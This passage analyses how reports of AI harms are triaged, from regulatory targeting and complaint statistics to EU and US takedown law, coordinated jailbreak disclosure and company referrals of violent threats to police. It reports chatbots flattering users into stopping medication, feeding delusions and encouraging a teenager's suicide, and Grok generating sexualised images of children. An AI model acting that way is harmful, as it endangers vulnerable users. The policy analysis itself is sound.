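Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how the regulator chose inspections. In their simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about pollution. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. This suggests that experienced staff can triage fairly well without a formal score. But J-PAL notes that officials may use their discretion to pursue their own goals.

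The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect under 1% of the workplaces they oversee (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*). From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme listed workplaces that had had high injury rates two years earlier and chose which to inspect by lottery. Using this lottery, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. They valued the prevented injuries at about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

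The true effect may be smaller. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces. It found that each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries over four years, a 4% drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is conservative because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. Even at 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the benefit would be about 12 times the cost.

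Johnson and colleagues then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections and a better list. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| How OSHA picks workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Highest injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
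| Largest predicted reduction from an inspection | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain thus comes from targeting workplaces with high average injury rates over four years, which needs no machine learning. Injury rates vary a lot by chance, so a workplace that had one terrible year may already be back to normal when the inspector arrives. A poor four-year average is better evidence of a lasting problem. Similarly, if a regulator ranks AI companies by last month's complaints, the ranking will partly reflect chance.

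Predicting where an inspection would help most added little beyond predicting where injuries would be highest. The share of harm that a response would avert probably matters more for AI harm reports than for inspections, because it varies more. A company can close an account in minutes, while local police may be able to do nothing about an anonymous user abroad.

Conversable Economist also recommends keeping some randomness, so that no firm can be sure of escaping a visit. Randomness helps research too, since Johnson and colleagues could measure the effect of inspections only because OSHA had used a lottery. Similarly, a tier that never opens low-scoring reports can't find out whether its scores are wrong, which is one argument for auditing closed reports.

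Agencies can also rank cases by how easy they are to prove. Conversable Economist describes how the US tax authority audits many poor people who claim a tax credit, because its computers make their errors easy to show. Suppose it instead audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, found nothing in nine cases and collected $500,000 in the tenth. The average audit would bring in $50,000, but only 10% of the audits would succeed. A police unit has the same problem if its superiors judge it by the share of AI referrals that end in charges. Its safest choice is to pursue the easy cases and ignore a report that carries a 5% chance of an attack.

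### A simulation of an AI supervisor

A tier that handles reports depends on people continuing to send them, whereas inspectors can look for problems themselves. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates how a supervisory body's choices might affect whether people keep reporting.

In an average month, the imaginary body receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced testing and five from experts. It can do only half the work these reports require. Each report has a potential damage, a handling cost, and an "accessibility" value from 0 to 1 that measures how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. Its priority score is log(1 + accessibility × damage).

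Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies: handling reports in order of arrival, at random, by highest priority, or by a mixture of priority and coverage of different types of risk. They ran 100 simulations of each, lasting 15 months. The last column below divides the average damage by the average cost:

| Policy | Potential damage per handled report | Cost per handled report | Damage per unit of cost |
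|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority and diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Choosing reports by priority instead of order of arrival roughly triples the damage addressed per report. The chosen reports also take more work, so the damage addressed per unit of work increases less, to about 2.4 times as much. The priority score leaves out the work needed to handle a report, which probably explains why the body picked reports that take more of it. The mixed policy covers more types of risk and still addresses 95% as much damage per unit of work as the pure priority policy.

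Handling reports in order of arrival left severe ones waiting among trivial ones as the backlog grew, and gave little attention to AI alignment and interpretability. Random selection was similarly poor at finding severe reports. The priority policy, and to a lesser extent the mixed policy, tended to neglect ordinary users, who reported problems such as a bad user experience or content moderation failures.

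These findings depend on Cebrian and colleagues' assumptions that the scale of damage in expert reports was five times that in users' reports, and that experts never reported privacy problems, misinformation or bias. Under these assumptions, a policy that favours damaging reports will also favour experts. But the most serious report might come from someone who is not an expert, such as the mother of a teenager whom a chatbot had encouraged to kill himself.

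They then added feedback. In this version, each group of reporters becomes more motivated to report if the body handles more of the group's reports than the group expected, and less motivated if it handles fewer. For example, suppose users expect the body to handle 50% of their reports and it handles 20%. If their motivation falls each month by half of that 30-point gap, or 15%, it is at about 52% of its original level after four months. Risks also become rarer when the body acts on reports about them, and more common again when it doesn't.

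Over time, experts reported more while users and crowdsourced testers reported less. Security and alignment problems declined, but user-experience and content-moderation problems came back. A body in this position could easily misread its own statistics, because users would be complaining less while their problems got worse. The drop in reporting is an assumption of the model, not an observation, but it's plausible because people tend to stop writing to an office that never answers.

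Cebrian and colleagues also tested their policies on the 152,296 conversations with toxic content in WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. The priority policy again dealt with the highest-scoring cases early, but this is a weak test. They measured damage with software that scores text for insults, threats and obscenity, so a polite request for help with a poisoning might score close to zero. Nobody had reported these conversations to a supervisor, so the data can't show how triage affects reporting.

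### When many weak reports reveal a harm

So far each report has been scored separately, but some harms show up only across many reports. Suppose a company normally gets five complaints a week that its chatbot told somebody to stop taking medication, and one week it gets 20. Any one of them might be a joke or a misunderstanding, so a tier that scores them one by one could close all 20. But if the complaints are independent and the true rate is still five a week, the chance of getting 20 or more is under one in a million.

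*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from April 2025. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and the chatbot encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't identified the problem beforehand, but users posted so many examples on social media that the company withdrew the update about a week later.

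Whether a tier notices such patterns depends on whether anyone has the job of looking for them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. By contrast, the staff who run the US database of vaccine side effects continually check for problems that are reported unusually often, and have discovered several side effects this way.

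*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) develops a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 30% of the complaints about self-harm advice, a ratio of 3. The chatbot may be harming them more often, or they may complain more readily. If they send at most twice as many complaints per harmful event as the average user, they must suffer harm at least 3/2 = 1.5 times as often as the average user. In general, the group's relative risk is at least β/b, where β is its share of reports divided by its share of users and b is the largest factor by which it could be over-reporting.

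The test runs continuously as reports arrive. In one version, each group has an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit unless the group's over-representation exceeds the chosen ratio. With 29 groups and a tolerated 10% chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its gambler reaches $290. If a group's over-representation doesn't exceed the ratio, its gambler has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching that sum, so the chance of any false alarm among the 29 groups is at most 10%.

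Dai and colleagues applied this and two similar tests to past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the test and the ratio. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. But Dai and colleagues looked only at reports that mentioned myocarditis, so at the time somebody would first have had to suspect that condition, as doctors did after seeing individual cases.

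### Who complains

The weakness of counting complaints is that some people complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues examined this by simulating complaints from rejected applicants in 2019 US mortgage data. They were looking for groups in which lenders often rejected people with healthy finances. At a ratio of 1.2, the gambling test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag a group when people with healthy finances complained most, compared with 403 when people with the weakest finances did, though the group it flagged in the second case was slightly less badly affected.

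A higher ratio gives more protection against this bias but requires many more reports. At a ratio of 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 complaints when people with healthy finances complained most. Even a ratio of 1.8 doesn't guarantee a correct result in the worst scenario, where one group sent 2.7 times as many complaints per wrongful rejection as average. Such a group could reach that ratio with only two-thirds of the average risk. Small groups also take longer to flag than large ones with the same relative risk, because they send fewer reports.

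Social media adds a bias towards harms that make good posts. Dai and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's flattery affected nearly everyone and was easy to joke about. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not act as publicly on these as it had on the flattery. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the delusions were harder to fix, though they suspect that Reddit's focus on individual stories also made the pattern less visible. People with such delusions are also unlikely to complain about them, because they believe the chatbot is telling them the truth.

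A viral post can also prompt many people to report the same event, or to imitate it. The 20 complaints about medication would be much weaker evidence if 15 of them came from people who had read the same post. Staff need to check that the reports are independent before treating a surge as evidence.

### Reports written with AI

Triage staff often judge a report quickly by how well written it is. A long, precise report used to be a sign that its sender had done some work. AI can now write one in seconds, but checking it can still take hours.

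Software maintainers saw this early because many projects pay for reports of security flaws. One such project was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Computer Weekly, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, received seven reports within 16 hours in early 2026, none of which identified a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* that on 1 February the project stopped paying for reports because it was receiving so many worthless ones.

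In March the project returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, and found that their quality had improved. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post, says that the volume had doubled again and that about 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly all of the reports showed signs of AI assistance, so rejecting anything that looks AI-written would have removed most of the real reports as well as the junk.

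Other organisations fared worse that spring. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or low-quality. Ending payments may have helped curl, but AI tools were also improving at the time, so it's hard to tell how much.

Better reports can create more work than junk does. Stenberg says he now spends almost all his days on them. For a real vulnerability, he has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Suppose a project gets 20 reports a month, three of them real, and a false report takes one hour while a real one takes 20. That's 77 hours of work. Another 20 junk reports would raise this to 97 hours, but another 20 with the same share of real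 ones would raise it to 154. Triage can reduce the hours spent on junk, but not the hours needed to fix real flaws.

Some methods for handling junk security reports could also work for AI harm reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes HackerOne's efforts to filter out noise early and an industry group's plan to write templates and guidance for maintainers. A template for harm reports could ask for the date, the account and the text of the conversation, which most honest users can supply easily.

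But harm reports are harder to check than reports of software flaws. A maintainer can run the code to confirm a flaw, but a regulator can't rerun someone's past conversation with a chatbot, and AI can fake a transcript as easily as a complaint. The company that runs the chatbot can compare the transcript with its own logs, if it has kept them, so it can check many reports more easily than anyone else, including reports against itself.

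## Reports made first to developers and platforms

People harmed through an AI system usually complain first to the company whose service they were using. If the company ignores them, their options depend on where they live. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services that has applied in full since February 2024, gives them a series of further steps.

### From a notice to a decision

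Suppose a woman in Belgium finds an AI-made nude image of herself on a social network. Under the final text of the Digital Services Act, published by the Council of the EU, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they believe is illegal. Her notice should give the image's exact web address, explain why the image is illegal, include her name and email address, and state that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate. People reporting child sexual abuse material can leave out their names.

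These details let the platform find and judge the image without writing back to her. If a diligent host could tell from the notice that the image is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the law treats the platform as knowing about it. The platform can then become liable if it leaves the image up.

The platform must confirm receipt, then tell her its decision and how she can challenge it. It must do both "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of hours or days, so she may find it hard to tell a slow answer from a refusal. (If a host suspects a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, it must also promptly inform the authorities.)

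If the platform leaves the image up, she can complain through its internal system free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software. If the platform removes the image, the person who posted it receives a statement of reasons and can complain through the same system.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions internally and that platforms reversed 30% of them. An outside body would need about 8,000 full-time staff for two years to review that many appeals at ten minutes each. But the appeals concerned decisions about users' own content and accounts, so the 30% is a poor guide to how often platforms reverse a refusal to remove someone else's post.

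Small companies must accept notices but don't have to run an internal complaints system. This leaves a gap for AI harms, because a company with only a handful of people can run an app that "undresses" photographs.

### Taking the dispute outside the company

The woman can also take her dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body without using the internal system first. The service is free or nearly free to her, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform, but she can go to court at any stage.

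Nine of these bodies now work together in a network, according to Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide. How much it could do depended on the type of dispute:

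| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share in which the Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |

The 63% is not the platforms' error rate, since people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong. The bigger difference is in the third column. If a platform doesn't send the Centre a post that is still up, staff can often open it from the user's link. They can't do this for a suspended account, so they depend on the platform, which usually sends nothing useful. The Centre then decides in the user's favour by default, as it did in 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total.

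A dispute about a private chatbot conversation would resemble one about a suspended account, because only the company's logs can confirm a user's transcript. An appeals body for chatbot disputes would therefore need a way to make companies keep those logs and hand them over.

Winning also does little for users if the platform ignores the result. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that another settlement body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. The figure makes complaints look stronger than they were, because many of those decisions rested on missing information. In cases with a substantive legal review, the share was 72.1%. But complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and under 7% of cases against Meta. At Appeals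 Centre Europe, three campaign groups submitted over 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time, but Hughes says the vast majority of the offending posts are still online.

The prospect of a review can still lead a platform to reconsider a decision. User Rights first sends each complaint to the platform, which can reverse its decision before the case goes further. Eder and colleagues report that platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, although the share was only about 2% at one platform.

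These bodies would be overwhelmed if many more people used them. Platforms rejected roughly 58 million internal appeals a year, about 2,400 for each dispute that Appeals Centre Europe received. If users had taken 1% of those rejections to settlement bodies, the bodies would have received 580,000 cases a year. The Centre's eligible disputes grew ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026.

The Centre may also be of little help to the woman with the fake image. It judges posts by the platform's own rules and does not take cases about impersonation or child sexual abuse material, so she would have to argue that the image breaks the platform's policy on nudity.

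### Trusted flaggers

The Act also requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers". An organisation with expertise in a type of illegal content can apply to its national regulator for this status. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that these notices should be more accurate than those of ordinary users. Prioritising them should therefore raise the share of valid notices among those a platform reviews first. The regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger whose notices are careless, which discourages defensive over-reporting.

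But trusted flagger status brings no money. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven trusted flaggers. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another could report only ten links at a time to one platform, through a form that expired after an hour. A third said it used to email whole reports to Meta, which now accepts 20 links at a time. At that limit, a flagger with 600 links must file 30 reports and track the answer to each.

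This was a small group of volunteers, and Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview the platforms. The French child-protection group e-Enfance (2026) rates Meta more favourably, placing it in the best of six classes for its dedicated portal, tracking of notices and handling of appeals. Both accounts could be right, since a well-organised portal can still limit how much a flagger sends.

There were more than 70 trusted flaggers by May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. The Commission published draft guidelines that month and planned to finish them in the second half of the year. A common reporting form for all platforms would probably help flaggers more than adding more flaggers would, because each new one has to learn every platform's procedure.

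### Complaints to regulators, and the AI services covered

A user can also complain to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, that a platform has broken the Act. A coordinator might, for example, act on evidence that a platform never answers notices, without settling a dispute over any particular image. Coordinators must publish information each year on the complaints they receive, as the Danish Agency for Digital Government explains in its *Annual activity report*.

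The European Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a coordinator sees signs of a systemic problem at one of them, it can refer the matter to the Commission with the supporting facts. The Commission decides whether to open a case. Once it does, the coordinator in the company's home country can no longer pursue the same conduct. This prevents duplicated work, but the coordinator can't step in if the Commission is slow.

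ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. The group has 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce its risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that it remains unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself.

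The Commission has said that the Act could also cover large AI models built into a service it has already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. This matters for Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

The Digital Services Act's rules on notices apply to hosting services, and its rules on internal complaints, settlement bodies and trusted flaggers apply to online platforms. A search engine that answers one person in private is not clearly either one. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT may therefore have no right under the Act to a decision on their report, or to an appeal, even though OpenAI must assess the risk of such advice.

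### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The US Take It Down Act covers far fewer harms but sets a deadline. It applies to intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the person's consent. Platforms must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours of receiving a valid request (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). The duty covers websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for user-generated content. People who post such images can face criminal penalties.

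In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, advises people to report a platform to the agency if the platform has not removed the image or responded after 48 hours. The complaint can help the FTC build a case, but it doesn't get the image removed.

To show that the deadline has passed, the victim needs proof of when the time limit began. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and send status updates. European trusted flaggers have had a similar argument over whether to measure a platform's speed from when they send a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it. Measuring from acknowledgement lets a platform look faster by acknowledging notices late.

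The FTC began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026 and has so far used the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid. Shortly before that date, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The next step would be a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 could owe about $53 million. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet, so companies can't be sure how serious the threat of penalties is.

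A 48-hour limit also gives a platform good reason to remove an image when it can't tell in time whether the request is honest, and somebody could exploit this to suppress a lawful picture. For intimate images this risk is probably worth accepting, because a platform can restore a wrongly removed picture, but a victim can't undo two more weeks of circulation.

The warning letters also show that a removal rule does little about the tool itself. The FTC objected that the 12 companies seemed to have no process for requesting removal. Under this Act, a nudify company could add a request form and keep selling its product.

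### Grok: one owner for the model and the platform

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to alter it. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. Users had Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

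On 7 January 2026, Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and of minors, according to Jaruszewski (2026) in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*. Musk already faced possible legal consequences by then. The case should have been easy to resolve at the lowest tier, because X hosted the images and its owner could also have the model changed, so nobody had to persuade a separate company. But shared ownership also meant that no independent developer or platform could insist on a fix.

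Complaints about single images were a poor remedy. If each of the 23,000 images had needed a notice and ten minutes of review, X's staff would have spent about 3,800 hours on them while Grok made more. Many victims would never have sent a notice because they didn't know the image existed. Blocking requests for such images in Grok would have prevented new ones without anyone having to complain.

Public authorities have powers better suited to this, but they have been slow. The Commission opened an investigation under the DSA, and in December 2026 Vergnolle was still describing it as a test of whether the Act can be enforced. The Commission can order interim measures if users risk serious damage during an investigation, but it must first find that the company appears to have broken the Act. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026)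 mentions that Virginia and Oregon had sued over Grok's images of children by late November, more than ten months after Jaruszewski's article. The removal duty in the US Take It Down Act came too late to help because platforms had until May 2026 to comply.

Some lawmakers have since tried to ban the tools themselves. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December 2026. Minnesota also passed a ban, which xAI sued to block in July. Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but thinks Minnesota's law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. Even if a court agrees, a narrower law could still target the tools.

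### When the platform can't change the model

When the developer and the platform are separate companies, a complaint can reach people who want to help but can't. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an AI incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the apps that use a model, so no single company sees all of them.

Suppose 50 companion apps use the same model, and once a month in each app it sends a sexual message to a child. Each app maker gets one complaint a month and may reasonably treat it as an isolated incident. If every app maker passed its complaints on, the model's developer would see 50 a month. Even if only ten did, ten similar complaints from unrelated apps would be much stronger evidence of a fault in the model than ten from a single app.

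To act on a forwarded complaint, the developer needs the offending reply, the model version, the time, the conversation that led up to the reply, and any hidden instructions or filters that the app maker added. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model or the app is at fault, and each company can blame the other. But the conversation may be private, and here it involves a child. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that the businesses running a system can't always monitor the text that users enter. The app maker could remove names and send only the relevant part, though this takes staff time and can delete the context that explains the failure.

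Developers could make this routine through their contracts with app makers. A contract could require the app maker to forward certain complaints within a few days, and the developer to answer each with a fix or a reason for not making one. The app maker should still be responsible for answering the parents, who can't be expected to know which company supplied the model. The app maker should also repeat the test after the fix, because its own instructions may bring the fault back.

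### Getting one flaw report to every affected developer

Bommasani and colleagues want reports of jailbreaks that work on several models to reach every affected developer. At present a researcher would have to find the right contact at each company and accept its terms.

A coordinator could simplify reporting. A researcher would send it one report with the prompt, the reply, the date and the models tested. The coordinator would try the prompt on other models, merge duplicate reports, alert each developer whose model failed and set a date for publication. Suppose five researchers find the same jailbreak and it works on eight developers' models. If each researcher contacts every developer, they send 40 reports. With a coordinator, the researchers send five reports and the coordinator sends eight, so each developer has one report to triage instead of five.

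Without a publication date, a developer can ignore a private warning indefinitely. But publication also informs attackers, and some copies of open-weight models will never get the fix. Telling more developers in advance also raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the jailbreak, telling eight of them creates about an 8% chance of a leak, and telling 50 creates a 39% chance. For a dangerous flaw, the coordinator should therefore start with the developers whose models it has found to be vulnerable, rather than tell everyone on a mailing list.

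It would also have to check the fixes. A developer can block the exact prompt in the report in an afternoon, but a reworded version may still work. Testing ten variations on eight models takes only 80 attempts, which software can run cheaply, though somebody must judge the results.

### Why start with the company at all?

The reasons for reporting to the company first are mainly practical. The company can act fastest, already has the logs, and pays for the staff. No regulator could have reviewed the 165 million appeals in the European figures. A regulator that received every complaint directly would also spend much of its time asking companies for evidence before it could begin its review.

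The objection to sending reports to the company first is that it judges itself, which matters most when its own model caused the harm. Agreeing with the complaint may then mean an expensive repair and an admission that can be used against it in court, so the company is tempted to treat the complaint as a one-off and close it.

Companies' descriptions of their safeguards are not enough to show whether they resist that temptation. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child using ChatGPT appeared to be in crisis. According to Newsroom America, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested this with simulated child accounts and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The group is not a neutral tester, because its research also supports Oregon's legal action, and simulated children may behave differently from real ones. But a parent who never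 receives an alert has no way of knowing there was something to complain about, and only OpenAI can count how often that happens.

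## Company referrals of violent threats to police

AI companies have to assess threats made by their users as well as complaints about themselves. When somebody tells a chatbot that he wants to shoot his classmates, the company's staff may be the only other people who know, and they have to decide whether to call the police. People may die if staff don't report a real threat, but a mistaken report may send armed officers to somebody who was writing a novel.

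### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's process starts with software that scans conversations. The tools OpenAI lists include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the usage policies or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

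Investigators assess these more serious cases against "structured criteria", which OpenAI doesn't list. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

Banning a user and referring them to the police are separate decisions. A ban requires only a breach of OpenAI's rules, and the company does not refer most users it bans for violence to the police. Users can appeal a ban.

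Each stage removes false alarms but also loses some real cases. In the earlier base-rate example, human review left 72 people who were planning violence and 100 harmless users. Suppose a deeper investigation keeps 80% of the planners and removes 90% of the harmless users. The police then receive about 58 real cases and 10 false ones. That is high precision, but they never hear about 42 of the original 100 planners.

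OpenAI also has some options short of calling the police. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if the company deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). An alerted parent can search the teenager's bedroom for weapons, which OpenAI can't do. In October, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that it might pause the account after several such chats. If an adult lives alone, the company may have nobody to alert except the police.

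### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the shooting. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and gave that to the police too.

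OpenAI explained its decision in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible:

| | June 2025 | By February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What justified a referral | Credible and imminent planning | Imminent and credible risk, even without an explicit plan |
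| Target, means and timing of the attack | Apparently had to appear in the conversation | Need not appear |
| Who assessed difficult cases | Company staff | Company staff, with mental health and behavioural experts |
| The Tumbler Ridge account | Banned but not referred | Would be referred, according to OpenAI |

The first column relies on O'Leary's account after the shooting, and "apparently" is an inference from what she said had changed.

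She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", and the shooting had happened 16 days before her letter, so OpenAI had probably relaxed its criteria before the attack. If so, rechecking the accounts it had banned under the old criteria could have led it to refer the shooter's in time. Rechecking 5,000 accounts banned for violence at half an hour each, for example, would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year for one employee. A company that changes its referral threshold should probably recheck past bans routinely, starting with the cases its reviewers had found hardest.

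The case also makes "imminent" hard to interpret. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a rule covering only attacks expected within days would have missed it even if the user had fully disclosed her intentions. Since OpenAI says it would now refer the account, it must be using the term more loosely, perhaps to mean that the user could attack at any time.

British Columbia gives a different explanation of what went wrong. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's leaders declined. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that no court has tested these allegations and that OpenAI has not yet answered them on the merits. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the criteria were too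 narrow, OpenAI may already have fixed the main problem. If managers overruled reviewers who had applied the criteria correctly, broader criteria won't help much, and the company should instead change who makes the final decision.

On either account, a dozen people had looked at the posts, so the referral did not fail for lack of reviewers. The second account also shows that a ban doesn't necessarily end a dangerous person's access, even to the same chatbot. O'Leary promised better detection of users who return after a ban, regular reviews of the thresholds used by the automated systems, and direct contacts with Canadian police. The ministers had asked for those contacts, which suggests that getting a warning to the right officer had not been straightforward.

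### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria increased referrals.

The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who denies the accusation. The other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Even if both referrals were correct, two examples chosen by the company are very little evidence about the other 198 or more.

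OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months thereafter. It has committed to including anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or any particular error rate. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police judged worth pursuing. To publish it, OpenAI would need the police to tell it what happened to each case.

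OpenAI makes far fewer of these referrals than reports of child sexual exploitation, which US law requires. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the same six months. The referral figures cover a different period, but OpenAI now seems to contact the police about possible violence far more often than they urgently contact OpenAI.

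If each of the 200 referrals takes 20 hours to investigate, the total is 4,000 hours a quarter, or the work of about eight full-time investigators across all the countries involved. At this volume, total police hours are probably not the main constraint. A bigger problem may be that small local forces receive these referrals so rarely that the officer who opens one has never seen one and doesn't know what to ask the company for. A national contact point could help by building up experience, though it would add a step before an officer visits anyone.

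### Two referrals by Anthropic

Anthropic made two known referrals within about six weeks in 2026, with different results. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the timing of both.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking. As of early September, police had neither arrested nor charged him.

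The Florida woman wrote her threat against the sheriff's office early on a Saturday morning. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Wilkins adds that she apparently didn't know Anthropic's employees could read it.

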